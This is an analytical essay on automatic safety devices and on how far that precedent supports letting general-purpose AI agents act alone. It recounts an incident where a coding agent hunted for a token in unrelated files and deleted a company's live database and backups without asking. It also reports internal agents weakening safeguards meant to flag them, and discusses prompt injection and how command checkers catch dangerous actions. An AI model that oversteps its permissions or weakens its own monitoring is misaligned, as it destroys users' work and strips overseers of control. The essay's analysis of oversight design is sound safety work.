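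*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint, and the *recoverable set*, R, as the admissible states from which the backup, taking over now, would keep the system safe from then on. A car driving at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it has hit nothing, but not in a recoverable one.

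The monitor must therefore act at the edge of R, while the backup can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule that looks one step ahead:

- The complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state *x′* that it would lead to after one control interval.
- If *x′* is in R, the system carries out the command.
- If *x′* is not in R, the backup takes over at once.

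If the system starts in R, it stays there, because the monitor allows only steps that end in R and the backup keeps the system in R. This holds however bad the complex controller is, provided that the prediction is right.

Take a car on a straight road with a wall ahead. The backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At distance *d* and speed *v*, the state is recoverable if the car can stop in time:

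*v*² / (2 × 8) ≤ *d*

The car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second when the complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the command every tenth of a second. After one interval, the car would be 27.99 metres away at 20.2 metres per second and would need 25.50 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. After a second interval of acceleration, it would be 25.96 metres away at 20.4 metres per second and would need 26.01 metres to stop, so the monitor blocks the command. The backup controller brakes from 27.99 metres instead, and the car stops about 2.5 metres short of the wall.

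The guarantee depends on the braking figure. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at about 49 kilometres an hour under the same backup. Assuming 4 everywhere keeps the car safe in the wet, but on a dry road the monitor then interrupts a car travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 50 metres from the wall, twice as far away as necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off. A fixed approximation of R takes little computation to check but leaves out many states from which the system could recover.

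Proving beforehand that the backup is safe is also hard, and some newer designs avoid it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks made while the system runs. In its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the general approach, in which the system can always revert to the last safe path it computed.

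None of these methods can find a safe state for a system that lacks one, because a recoverable state must lead to one where the system can remain, or at least to a point where a pilot can take over. The monitor also prevents only the harms that somebody wrote into the constraints. In the example, a car stopped in front of the wall counts as safe because the constraints do not include the lorry behind it.

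### Who pays for the safe state

The lorry case suggests a deeper objection. Perhaps no state is safe in itself, and "safe" only means that whoever chose the state accepts its drawbacks. A disconnected generator is safe for its owner but may be dangerous for the grid. A trading halt protects the market but hurts the investor who needs cash that afternoon. In San Francisco, the stopped cars mostly kept their passengers out of crashes while obstructing firefighters and other drivers. The European definition covers only crash risk, so a car blocking an ambulance can satisfy it.

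The objection is entirely right about the test of affordable mistakes, and it changes the setpoint. Suppose a company loses $5 when a car waits needlessly at a dark junction, and a crash there would cost $100,000. Counting only its own loss, the company should have the car wait whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.005%. If the delay to other people, including a small chance of holding up an ambulance, brings the cost of a needless wait to $1,000, the setpoint rises 200-fold, to about 1%. A company that leaves out other people's costs will therefore stop its cars far too often, believing it is being cautious. Smith writes that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles.

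The other tests hold up better against this objection. Uncooled fuel melts no matter who pays for the pumps, and a car with a flat battery stays where it is. A missile battery has no harmless option, however the harm is shared. The objection also leaves large differences of degree, since losing a day of electricity and killing an aircrew are both harms, but the second is far worse.

When the dispute is over who bears the harm, regulators can make the operator take harm to others into account. A California law that took effect in stages up to 1 July 2026 requires operators to keep a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Under Smith's floor, blocking a live lane would also count as failure. Regulators would still need data on how long the cars block the road to set the right threshold. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors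 those figures for the night of the power cut.

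## Whether the automation stayed narrow and fixed in advance

Defenders of automatic protection say that it does only a few things, under conditions that people set beforehand. The second claim has held up better. In all seven cases, people still write or compute the rules before the device acts. Network defence is the nearest to an exception, because CrowdStrike sends out new criteria several times a day. But most of the devices now do more than their first versions did, or do it in more places.

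The table gives the three aircraft systems a row each, because they differ too much to share one.

| Case | Time budget | Trigger | Permitted action | Who takes over afterwards | How scope grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Seconds to 30 minutes | Two of four channels pass a setpoint | Drop the control rods, start emergency cooling | Operators, for days | A few backup actions |
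| Grid protection | Under a second for a short circuit, minutes for an overload | Impedance, voltage or frequency passes a setpoint | Disconnect a line, a generator or customers | Grid operators | More actions, changed surroundings |
| TCAS | 15–35 seconds | Time to closest approach | Tell pilots to climb or descend | Pilots | Priority over controllers |
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds | Predicted recovery path meets the ground | Roll level and pull up | The pilot | More types of aircraft |
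| MCAS | None, since it only corrected the feel of the controls | High angle of attack | Push the nose down | Pilots | New trigger, stronger action (later cut back) |
| Trading halts | Seconds to minutes | Price moves past a threshold | Pause trading | Traders | Single stocks, price bands |
| Emergency braking | 0.6–2.5 seconds | Time to collision | Brake | The driver | Pedestrians, higher speeds |
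| Missile defence | 2 seconds to half a minute | Speed, course and identity match a rule | Fire | The crew | New targets, new surroundings |
| Network defence | Seconds to half an hour | Activity matches a rule or scores as an attack | Block, quarantine, isolate, disable | Security staff | New triggers, stronger action, longer list |

### Four ways for scope to grow

A device can gain *new triggers* and respond to things it used to ignore. Trading halts began with the whole market and spread to single stocks. Emergency braking now responds to pedestrians as well as cars. Patriot's designers added ballistic missiles to the aircraft it already targeted, and network defences added statistical scores to their human-written rules. MCAS could activate in more situations after Boeing removed the condition that the *g*-force also had to be high. Each trigger adds its own false trips. If each one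 causes a false trip every ten years on average, a device with five will have one every two years.

Its action can also become *stronger or repeated*, as with MCAS. Suppose a false trip costs $1,000 and a failure to trip when needed costs $99,000. By the decision rule, the device should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If engineers strengthen the action so that a false trip costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about 34%, and the old setpoint becomes far too sensitive. An action also becomes stronger in effect when people lose the right to refuse it. Pilots must now follow TCAS over a controller, and the American braking rule will bar carmakers from fitting an off switch.

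Engineers can move a device to a new environment, as they did when they reused Safeguard's logic in Patriot. A reading that indicated a 1% chance of danger in the old environment indicates only about 0.1% where danger is ten times rarer. The environment can also change while the device stays the same. In Spain, wind and solar plants replaced many of the power stations that used to hold the voltage steady, but relays kept tripping at their old settings. This kind of growth is the easiest to miss because no engineer has to propose it.

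Finally, designers can give a device a *longer list of actions*. Network defence has changed most in this way, going from dropping packets to cutting off people and computers. Grid engineers added load shedding and wide-area schemes, exchanges added price bands alongside trading halts, and the 1984 rule gave reactors more backup systems. Actions can interfere with one another, and the number of combinations to test grows faster than the list. Doubling the list from three actions to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15.

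The scope of automatic protection also shrinks, usually after a disaster. The reach of American relays shrank after the 2003 blackout, and MCAS lost some of its authority after the two crashes. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the tail as separate safety issues.

### Does a cheap safe state keep a device narrow?

Some devices may have stayed narrow because one action could reach a safe state with little harm, leaving designers little reason to add others. The reactor fits this explanation, since designers have needed no cleverer way to stop the chain reaction than dropping the rods.

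Network defence is the clearest case against the idea that automation stays narrow when its safe state does little harm. An isolated laptop passes all four tests of a safe state, yet the list of automatic actions has grown most in network defence. TCAS and Auto GCAS have no such safe state but have kept to one or two manoeuvres. A safe state that does little harm may even encourage growth, because designers can add actions without much fear of mistakes. Reactors probably stayed narrow more because one action is enough than because a false trip does little harm.

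### Regulators and adversaries

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, offers two other explanations in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He measures danger by *damage potential*, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts and how long the correction takes. It also depends on the number of identical copies, because they share the same flaws, whereas thousands of people rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

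Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. One is a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes after an operator fires it at a known or likely target. The other, the Israeli Harpy, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Even if both used the same software to recognise radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target.

Scharre argues that war differs from other dangerous work in two ways. An enemy looks for ways to deceive a weapon, whereas nobody at a nuclear plant is trying to make it fail. War also has no outside regulator who can call a halt when automatic weapons start reacting to one another, as a stock market's regulator can by imposing circuit breakers.

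Outside regulation explains much of why some automation stayed narrow and some didn't. Reactor shutdown and TCAS both need a regulator's approval for changes, and both have changed slowly. No regulator has to approve a new action in a company's security software, and Microsoft could switch on automatic account containment by default. Regulators sometimes broaden automation themselves. For example, the SEC extended trading halts to single stocks, and NHTSA wants emergency braking to do more than carmakers think practical. Regulators can ensure that someone outside the company examines a change, but only if they know about it. The FAA had the power to examine MCAS but lacked the information it needed.

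Automation could stay narrow because it has no adversary. This explanation fits reactors, TCAS and Auto GCAS, which have no adversary and have stayed fairly narrow. It also fits network defence, which has not stayed narrow, because attackers study fixed rules and work around them, so defenders have to keep changing theirs. The explanation fails for MCAS, which grew without any adversary, and for emergency braking. It only partly fits missile defence. Phalanx has been in service since 1980 and still only shoots, although armed forces have also moved it ashore to stop rockets and mortar rounds. Trading halts are hard to classify, because traders are not trying to defeat a halt but still change their behaviour when one is near.

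Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gives a more reassuring history of these weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that American forces have used autonomous functions for eight decades, but fully autonomous weapons only in "rigidly prescribed situations". Designers limited what such a weapon could attack, how large an area it could search and for how long. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships.

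Work also describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search became longer or wider. The Pentagon stopped this growth itself even though it had an adversary and no outside regulator, so neither the absence of an adversary nor outside regulation is strictly necessary for keeping a weapon narrow.

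Work's history is less convincing on supervised weapons. Work counts Patriot among them and says it can quickly return to human control when friendly aircraft are near. Patriot crews had that option in 2003, but the three airmen still died. Limits on target type also don't help when the software misclassifies an object.

Scharre and Work agree more than their emphasis suggests. Scharre accepts that supervised automatic fire has clear value against attacks too large for people to handle, and counts at least 30 countries that have it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further, arguing that keeping a person in the loop can make a system work worse, for example when a ship must defend itself at superhuman speed.

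Where there is time, Scharre prefers a design like C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Its software finds the incoming round and marks off sectors around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire, and a person still approves each target. The Army developed it after the Patriot shootdowns. C-RAM added an automatic safeguard and kept the human one, so automating more functions need not mean less control.

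### Perrow's warning about adding safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to distrust growth even when each step is sensible. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, explains his view that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both *complex*, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. His examples include nuclear plants, aircraft, weapons and financial systems.

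Four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. According to Scharre, several automatic safeguards acted within 13 seconds. One was a valve that opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover this because the valve's indicator had also failed. If Perrow is right, every added safeguard is another part that can fail and confuse people. He recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, shrinking them, or redesigning them so that failures spread less easily.

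In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, and these changes often reduce complexity.

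This reply supports safety engineering in general but does little to support automatic protection. Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. By their reasoning, a reactor that loses its decay heat through its walls is better than one with more automatic pumps.

Perrow's theory also covers only some of the failures in the seven cases. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it applies to a very small category of accidents and does not define its terms clearly. The Iberian blackout and the Flash Crash fit the theory well, since many devices and programs followed their own rules and together made things worse. Salem and MCAS do not, because ordinary checks could have caught the bad maintenance at Salem and the dependence of MCAS on one sensor. Those two cases are a reason to put more weight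 on reviewing changes than Perrow's theory suggests.

### Growth that helped and growth that harmed

Some extensions of automation have saved lives, such as the better emergency braking in newer cars. Others have made protection more reliable, such as the second automatic release for reactor breakers after Salem. Refusing to extend automation can also do harm, as it did when Spanish operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand and when the F-16 fleet waited about two decades for Auto GCAS.

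The harmful extensions mostly lacked a fresh safety review. With MCAS, the gap is well documented:

- Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the stronger version, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.
- The change did not trigger a new assessment because it did not affect what was considered the most critical phase of flight, according to a New York Times report cited in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*.
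- Boeing gave the FAA no documents detailing the change, although the agency's flight-test staff knew of it, according to an inspector general's findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

The rule about the critical phase of flight was the wrong test because it depended on when MCAS would act, while the danger came from how strongly and how often it could act. Patriot had a similar gap, since the Army came to rely on an automatic mode with known errors that its developers had not fully fixed.

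A review does not guarantee a good result. The SEC approved price bands for single stocks, and they still added to the disruption of August 2015. Automation can also turn out well without a review, as emergency braking did when carmakers extended it for years without asking a regulator's permission. Reviews probably matter most where a false activation can kill, as with a weapon or an aircraft's controls, because there may be no warning before the first serious mistake.

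### What the famous cases leave out

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, which distorts the comparison. Suppose engineers extend 100 devices and five of the extensions lead to disaster. If investigators study all five disasters but only five of the other 95 extensions, half of the extensions they study will have led to disaster, although the true share is 5%.

The link between harm and missing reviews has the same weakness. Investigators search the records for a skipped review after a crash but not after an uneventful upgrade. Perrow argues that accident inquiries in general blame conditions found at the site without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. The main reason to accept the finding about reviews is therefore that a setpoint chosen for a weak action or a rare use is likely to be wrong for a stronger or more common one.

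The choice of cases also favours narrow devices, because people tend to use the word "protection" for a machine that does one thing. A machine that takes on more tasks may get another name and drop out of the comparison. SAGE, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s, at first showed operators which weapons could reach an intruder and left them to give the order. According to Work, it could later send updates to the weapons with no person in between. Automatic braking counts as protection in an ordinary car, but in a driverless one it is part of a system that does all the driving. Bank software that freezes a payment card on suspicion of fraud works much like the network defences, yet hardly anyone calls it a protective device.

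A better comparison would include systems that never failed. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, come closest, with a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Many of the short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts found that machines gained tasks gradually, often through software updates, while operators moved from active control to passive supervision. The growth of Patriot's automation was therefore fairly ordinary for air defence, and most of the systems that grew this way are not known for a disaster.

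The catalogue has biases. Bode and Watts deliberately included three types of system that had shot down airliners, and they relied on public sources, including manufacturers' sales material. They also point out that crews may seldom use a system's automatic mode. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* similarly argues that common fears about military AI overlook how forces actually use such systems. So the catalogue is better evidence that the machines' abilities grew than that armed forces gave them more freedom to use those abilities.

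## Whether the precedent supports autonomy for general-purpose AI agents

The devices in the seven cases gained triggers, strength and new surroundings, but none gained the freedom to choose its own goal or method. A car that now brakes for pedestrians still only brakes. A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, so the older devices are a precedent for it only if some argument connects the two. The usual argument starts from speed:

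1. Machines may act alone where people are too slow.
2. More and more tasks now run at machine speed.
3. So AI agents should act alone in those tasks.

People who sell or promote agents come close to making this argument. A newsletter article, *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, describes "a new bottleneck: the human supervisor". Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands. It used to ask the user to approve each of these steps, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* complains that this means "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

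The second premise has some support. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and each week more than 10% of users run at least three agents at once. The share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Nobody can follow every step of several agents working on tasks that long.

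### Two meanings of "too slow"

In the older cases, a person is too slow to prevent the harm. With a coding agent, waiting for a person usually only delays the work, which costs money but breaks nothing.

Suppose an agent proposes a command that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $200,000. A reviewer would catch half of such mistakes, and the two-minute review costs $3. The review prevents an average loss of $100, so it is worth doing. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the review prevents an average loss of only one cent, and the agent should go ahead without it. The agent is equally fast in both cases, so its speed doesn't determine whether the review is worthwhile.

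Some agents will have limited time to act, for example while an intruder is moving through a network. Even then, the older devices support a weaker claim than the first premise. Engineers had months or years to decide what a relay should do and at which setpoint, so automating the relay moved the human decision to an earlier date, when there was time to make it properly. The first premise should therefore be that when nobody could act in time, a machine may take an action on a trigger, if people chose both beforehand.

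An agent could take such an action too, but the corrected premise doesn't justify letting it invent one. That would also require the agent's own choices to be about as reliable as choices that people have examined in advance. The need for speed is no evidence that they are, and it makes unreliable choices more dangerous because nobody can correct them in time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine task for the company on 24 April 2026. It was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

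When the agent's login details did not work, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, without stopping to ask for help, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). According to a post on Bubbles, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Somebody had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data and did not ask for confirmation.

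Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request from an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway kept those backups in the same volume as the data. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Most of the details come from Crane, who blames both the agent and Railway, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports.

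The task was not urgent, so the agent could have waited all weekend for working login details, and its speed only removed the chance to stop it. Ordinary security would also have prevented the loss, since a person holding the same token could have sent the same request. But few employees would search unrelated files for a key after a failed login. Crane adds that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken, so it evidently had the rules but nothing enforced them.

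### What testers can establish beforehand

A company might hope to find such behaviour in testing, as engineers do with relays. The two differ in almost everything a tester needs to know:

| | Distance relay | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Voltage and current | Any text, file or message it reads |
| What it can do | Open a breaker | Anything its permissions allow |
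| When it should act | When impedance falls below a setting | Depends on the task |
| How it can fail | Missed trip or false trip | Also by completing the task in a harmful way |
| How long a test stays valid | Until someone changes the settings or the grid changes | Until the developer replaces the model or the task changes |

An engineer can test a relay on every relevant combination of voltage and current in an afternoon. An agent that takes ten steps, with 20 commands to choose from at each, has about 10 trillion possible sequences (20¹⁰). Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than 300 years, without counting the different things the agent might read along the way.

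Testers can sample tasks instead. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent destroys data less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without losing any, and the result would hold only for similar tasks. Engineers didn't need that many trials to estimate how often a reactor's shutdown system fails, because they knew how often each part fails, but nobody can break a language model into parts with known failure rates.

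OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

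These rates do not show whether an agent is safe to leave alone, because an agent that gives up and reports the problem counts as a failure, just like one that deletes a database. A company deciding what to permit needs to know how often the second kind of failure happens. The rates also change so quickly that a test from the spring is out of date by the autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the independent evaluator METR, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

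Testers can examine an agent's permissions much more thoroughly than its judgment. Whether a token can delete live data has a definite answer, and testers at PocketOS could have found it by trying once to delete a dummy volume.

### Brittle rules, tired reviewers and fast attackers

Defenders of agents can reasonably reply that a device can pass every test and still be wrong because its rules are too crude. Patriot's software classified a Tornado jet as a missile, and a relay has no information about how many other lines are out. A more capable system could use flight plans, radio traffic and the wider situation, and might tell friend from enemy better.

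An AI model could help without being free to choose its own actions. Suppose that in 2003 a model had to agree before each Patriot launch, and that it would have rejected 90% of the mistaken targets and 2% of the real missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns killed three airmen, so the model would have saved 2.7 lives on average. It would also have let through an average of 0.18 of the nine real missiles. If each one killed 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, about five people would have died. To break even, the model could reject no more than about 1% of real missiles. Better judgment is therefore worth having, but somebody still has to measure it, and an enemy would try to fool the model.

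Another reply is that human approval is often a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic now has an automatic checker review commands instead, and by its account the checker matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. According to the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the checker caught 937 (89%). Hyrax also reports that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

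The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval. The catch rates are much stronger evidence, although Anthropic sells the product and ran the test. But they don't account for how many commands agents run. People let through 910 of the dangerous commands and the checker let through 116, about an eighth as many. If agents that no longer wait for approval run eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones will get through as before.

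People oversee agents better when they are asked to judge something substantial, such as a plan. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* recommends reviewing plans this way for long tasks, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who argue that a rule requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". In the researchers' data, experienced users let the agent run but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

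This evidence counts against having a person approve every command, but it does not support leaving the agent unchecked. Anthropic's checker can only allow or block what the agent proposes, so it acts as a protective device between the agent and the computer, with blocking as its one action. Unlike a relay, it is a trained model, so testers can sample its errors but cannot list them all.

Attackers do not wait for approval, so refusing to automate defence gives them an advantage. Automatic network defence already addresses this with a short list of temporary actions. Giving a defender's agent wider powers could backfire, because an attacker who slips instructions into something the agent reads gains the same powers.

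### How much control to give up

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) reject the argument's conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program a model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model picks between paths that a developer wrote, then picks a tool and its inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

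Mitchell and her colleagues then examine how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. Helpfulness and efficiency can improve, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow. Their argument depends on the last step, where an agent writes its own code and can open security holes that its developers did not foresee. Below that step, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer systems that keep some human control.

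Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The example supports keeping people in charge when they have minutes to decide and independent evidence to check, but not when they have only seconds. In missile defence, people have also shot down airliners and friendly aircraft on their own judgment.

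The paper argues value by value and does not count incidents, so it cannot show how large the risks are. It also defines full autonomy in two ways. Its table of levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. In the text, full autonomy means running code "beyond predefined constraints", which leaves out an agent confined to a sealed-off environment. The narrower definition makes the argument stronger, because an agent that can get around its constraints can also get around any protection built on them.

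Mitchell and colleagues also describe arguments for full autonomy. Some researchers think it would help people understand human intelligence or offset human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is reasonable, because the hoped-for benefits come from what the system can do, and nobody has shown that they require a system people cannot stop.

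A more practical defence comes from usage data. Anthropic's February 2026 study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that the freedom people give models "lags behind what they can handle". Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopted it early may have been faster anyway. Both findings concern ability, but the older devices were rarely limited because they lacked ability. Auto GCAS, for example, has full command of an F-16's controls, but its designers permit it only one recovery manoeuvre.

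Several recent frameworks draw this distinction between what a system can do and what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that does not have to follow from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written for a large company's internal use, rates capability and allowed autonomy separately, and uses the capability rating to inform but not determine the autonomy rating.

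Researchers do not yet use the label "fully autonomous" consistently. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as "not yet in operation" because its top level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight. By the table in Mitchell's paper, fully autonomous agents are already common.

One level of autonomy for a whole agent is also too coarse. An agent that spent half its time monitoring training runs and half writing serving code would average 52% on OpenAI's figures, which describes neither job. Code Newsletter's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the software company PostHog instead sorts tasks by how easy the work is to check and to undo. The agent works alone on tasks that are easy to check and easy to undo, such as fixing code formatting. A reviewer signs off work that is hard to check but easy to undo, and work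 that is easy to check but hard to undo passes through a final gate. The agent only advises on work that is hard to check and hard to undo.

PostHog's scheme leaves out how much harm waiting would do, probably because most code is not urgent. That harm matters, as the speed argument holds, but it should come after the other two questions, since having little time is no reason to let an agent do something that nobody can check or undo.

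### Automatic limits around the agent

The older cases support putting protective devices around an agent much more directly than they support giving the agent autonomy. The agent chooses its steps, and a simple device stops it at a limit people set beforehand. If an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, people are too slow to stop it, so the speed argument supports having a machine stop it.

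Rate limits give people time to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent clearing out old files starts deleting the wrong ones, and someone notices after half an hour. At 1,000 files a minute, it will have deleted 30,000, and a limit of ten a minute would reduce that to 300. But a rate limit does nothing against a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS.

**Reversible actions** give people more time to respond. If a hosting provider keeps every deleted volume for three days before erasing it, the owner has three days to react instead of nine seconds. The designers of a reactor or a missile battery can rarely add time like this.

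**Spending limits** are easy to enforce but hard to set. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A cap of $10,000 a day would stop at least one researcher in ten every day, mostly for no reason. It would also soon be out of date, since the median had risen 62% in a month. Like South Korea's fixed trading sidecar, the cap would have to be adjusted as normal levels change.

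Automatic pauses return control to a person. If Claude Code's checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. A single blocked command may be a false alarm, but repeated blocks suggest that the agent is trying to get around an obstacle, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Withdrawing a permission prevents the action altogether. A token that works only for web domains cannot delete a storage volume, whatever the agent attempts. Permissions can also expire when the task ends.

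Designers should limit the combined effect of an agent's actions as well as each action, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS. An agent limited to $100 per purchase can still make 50 purchases. Several agents can each stay within their limits and still do too much together, which will matter more as people run three or more at a time.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits, as the government cyber agencies advise. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

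People resist confining AI agents because it takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sealed-off environments as safe but laborious to maintain, because staff have to configure each new ability. Users who find this tiresome can switch off all the checks, just as annoyed drivers would switch off automatic braking. A somewhat looser limit that people leave on may protect them better than a strict one they turn off.

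### Stopping halfway through a task

A limit that stops an agent also needs to leave the work in a safe state. Pausing an agent that is drafting a document does no harm, because the draft can sit unfinished. Other tasks are dangerous only when partly done. If an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and is stopped after 60% have moved, staff are left with two incomplete databases, and new orders may be going to either.

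Stopping an agent takes one simple action, but it may leave behind a state that nobody planned. The agent's work may also continue through jobs it scheduled or other agents it started. Run-time assurance requires a monitor that can identify the states a backup can recover from, and nobody has listed those states for an open-ended task.

Database engineers solved a small version of this problem long ago with the *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The agent could move the records in 100 batches, each in its own transaction. If the whole move takes 50 minutes, stopping the agent undoes at most 30 seconds of work and leaves every record in exactly one database. The shop still needs a rule for finding a record during the move, but engineers can write it beforehand.

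Transactions do not cover actions outside the database. Nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it, and a refund does not fully undo a wrong payment. The best a designer can do is make the agent leave such steps until it has finished everything it might have to reverse, and ask before taking them.

A few agents cannot simply stop, because something depends on their next action. If an agent steers customers' traffic between servers all day, stopping it leaves the traffic unmanaged. This kind of agent needs a fail-operational arrangement, such as a fixed program that takes over with simpler rules.

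### The European demand for a safe state

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to monitor the system and override its output, and must remain aware that people tend to rely on machines too much.

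This part of the Act does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* reports, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

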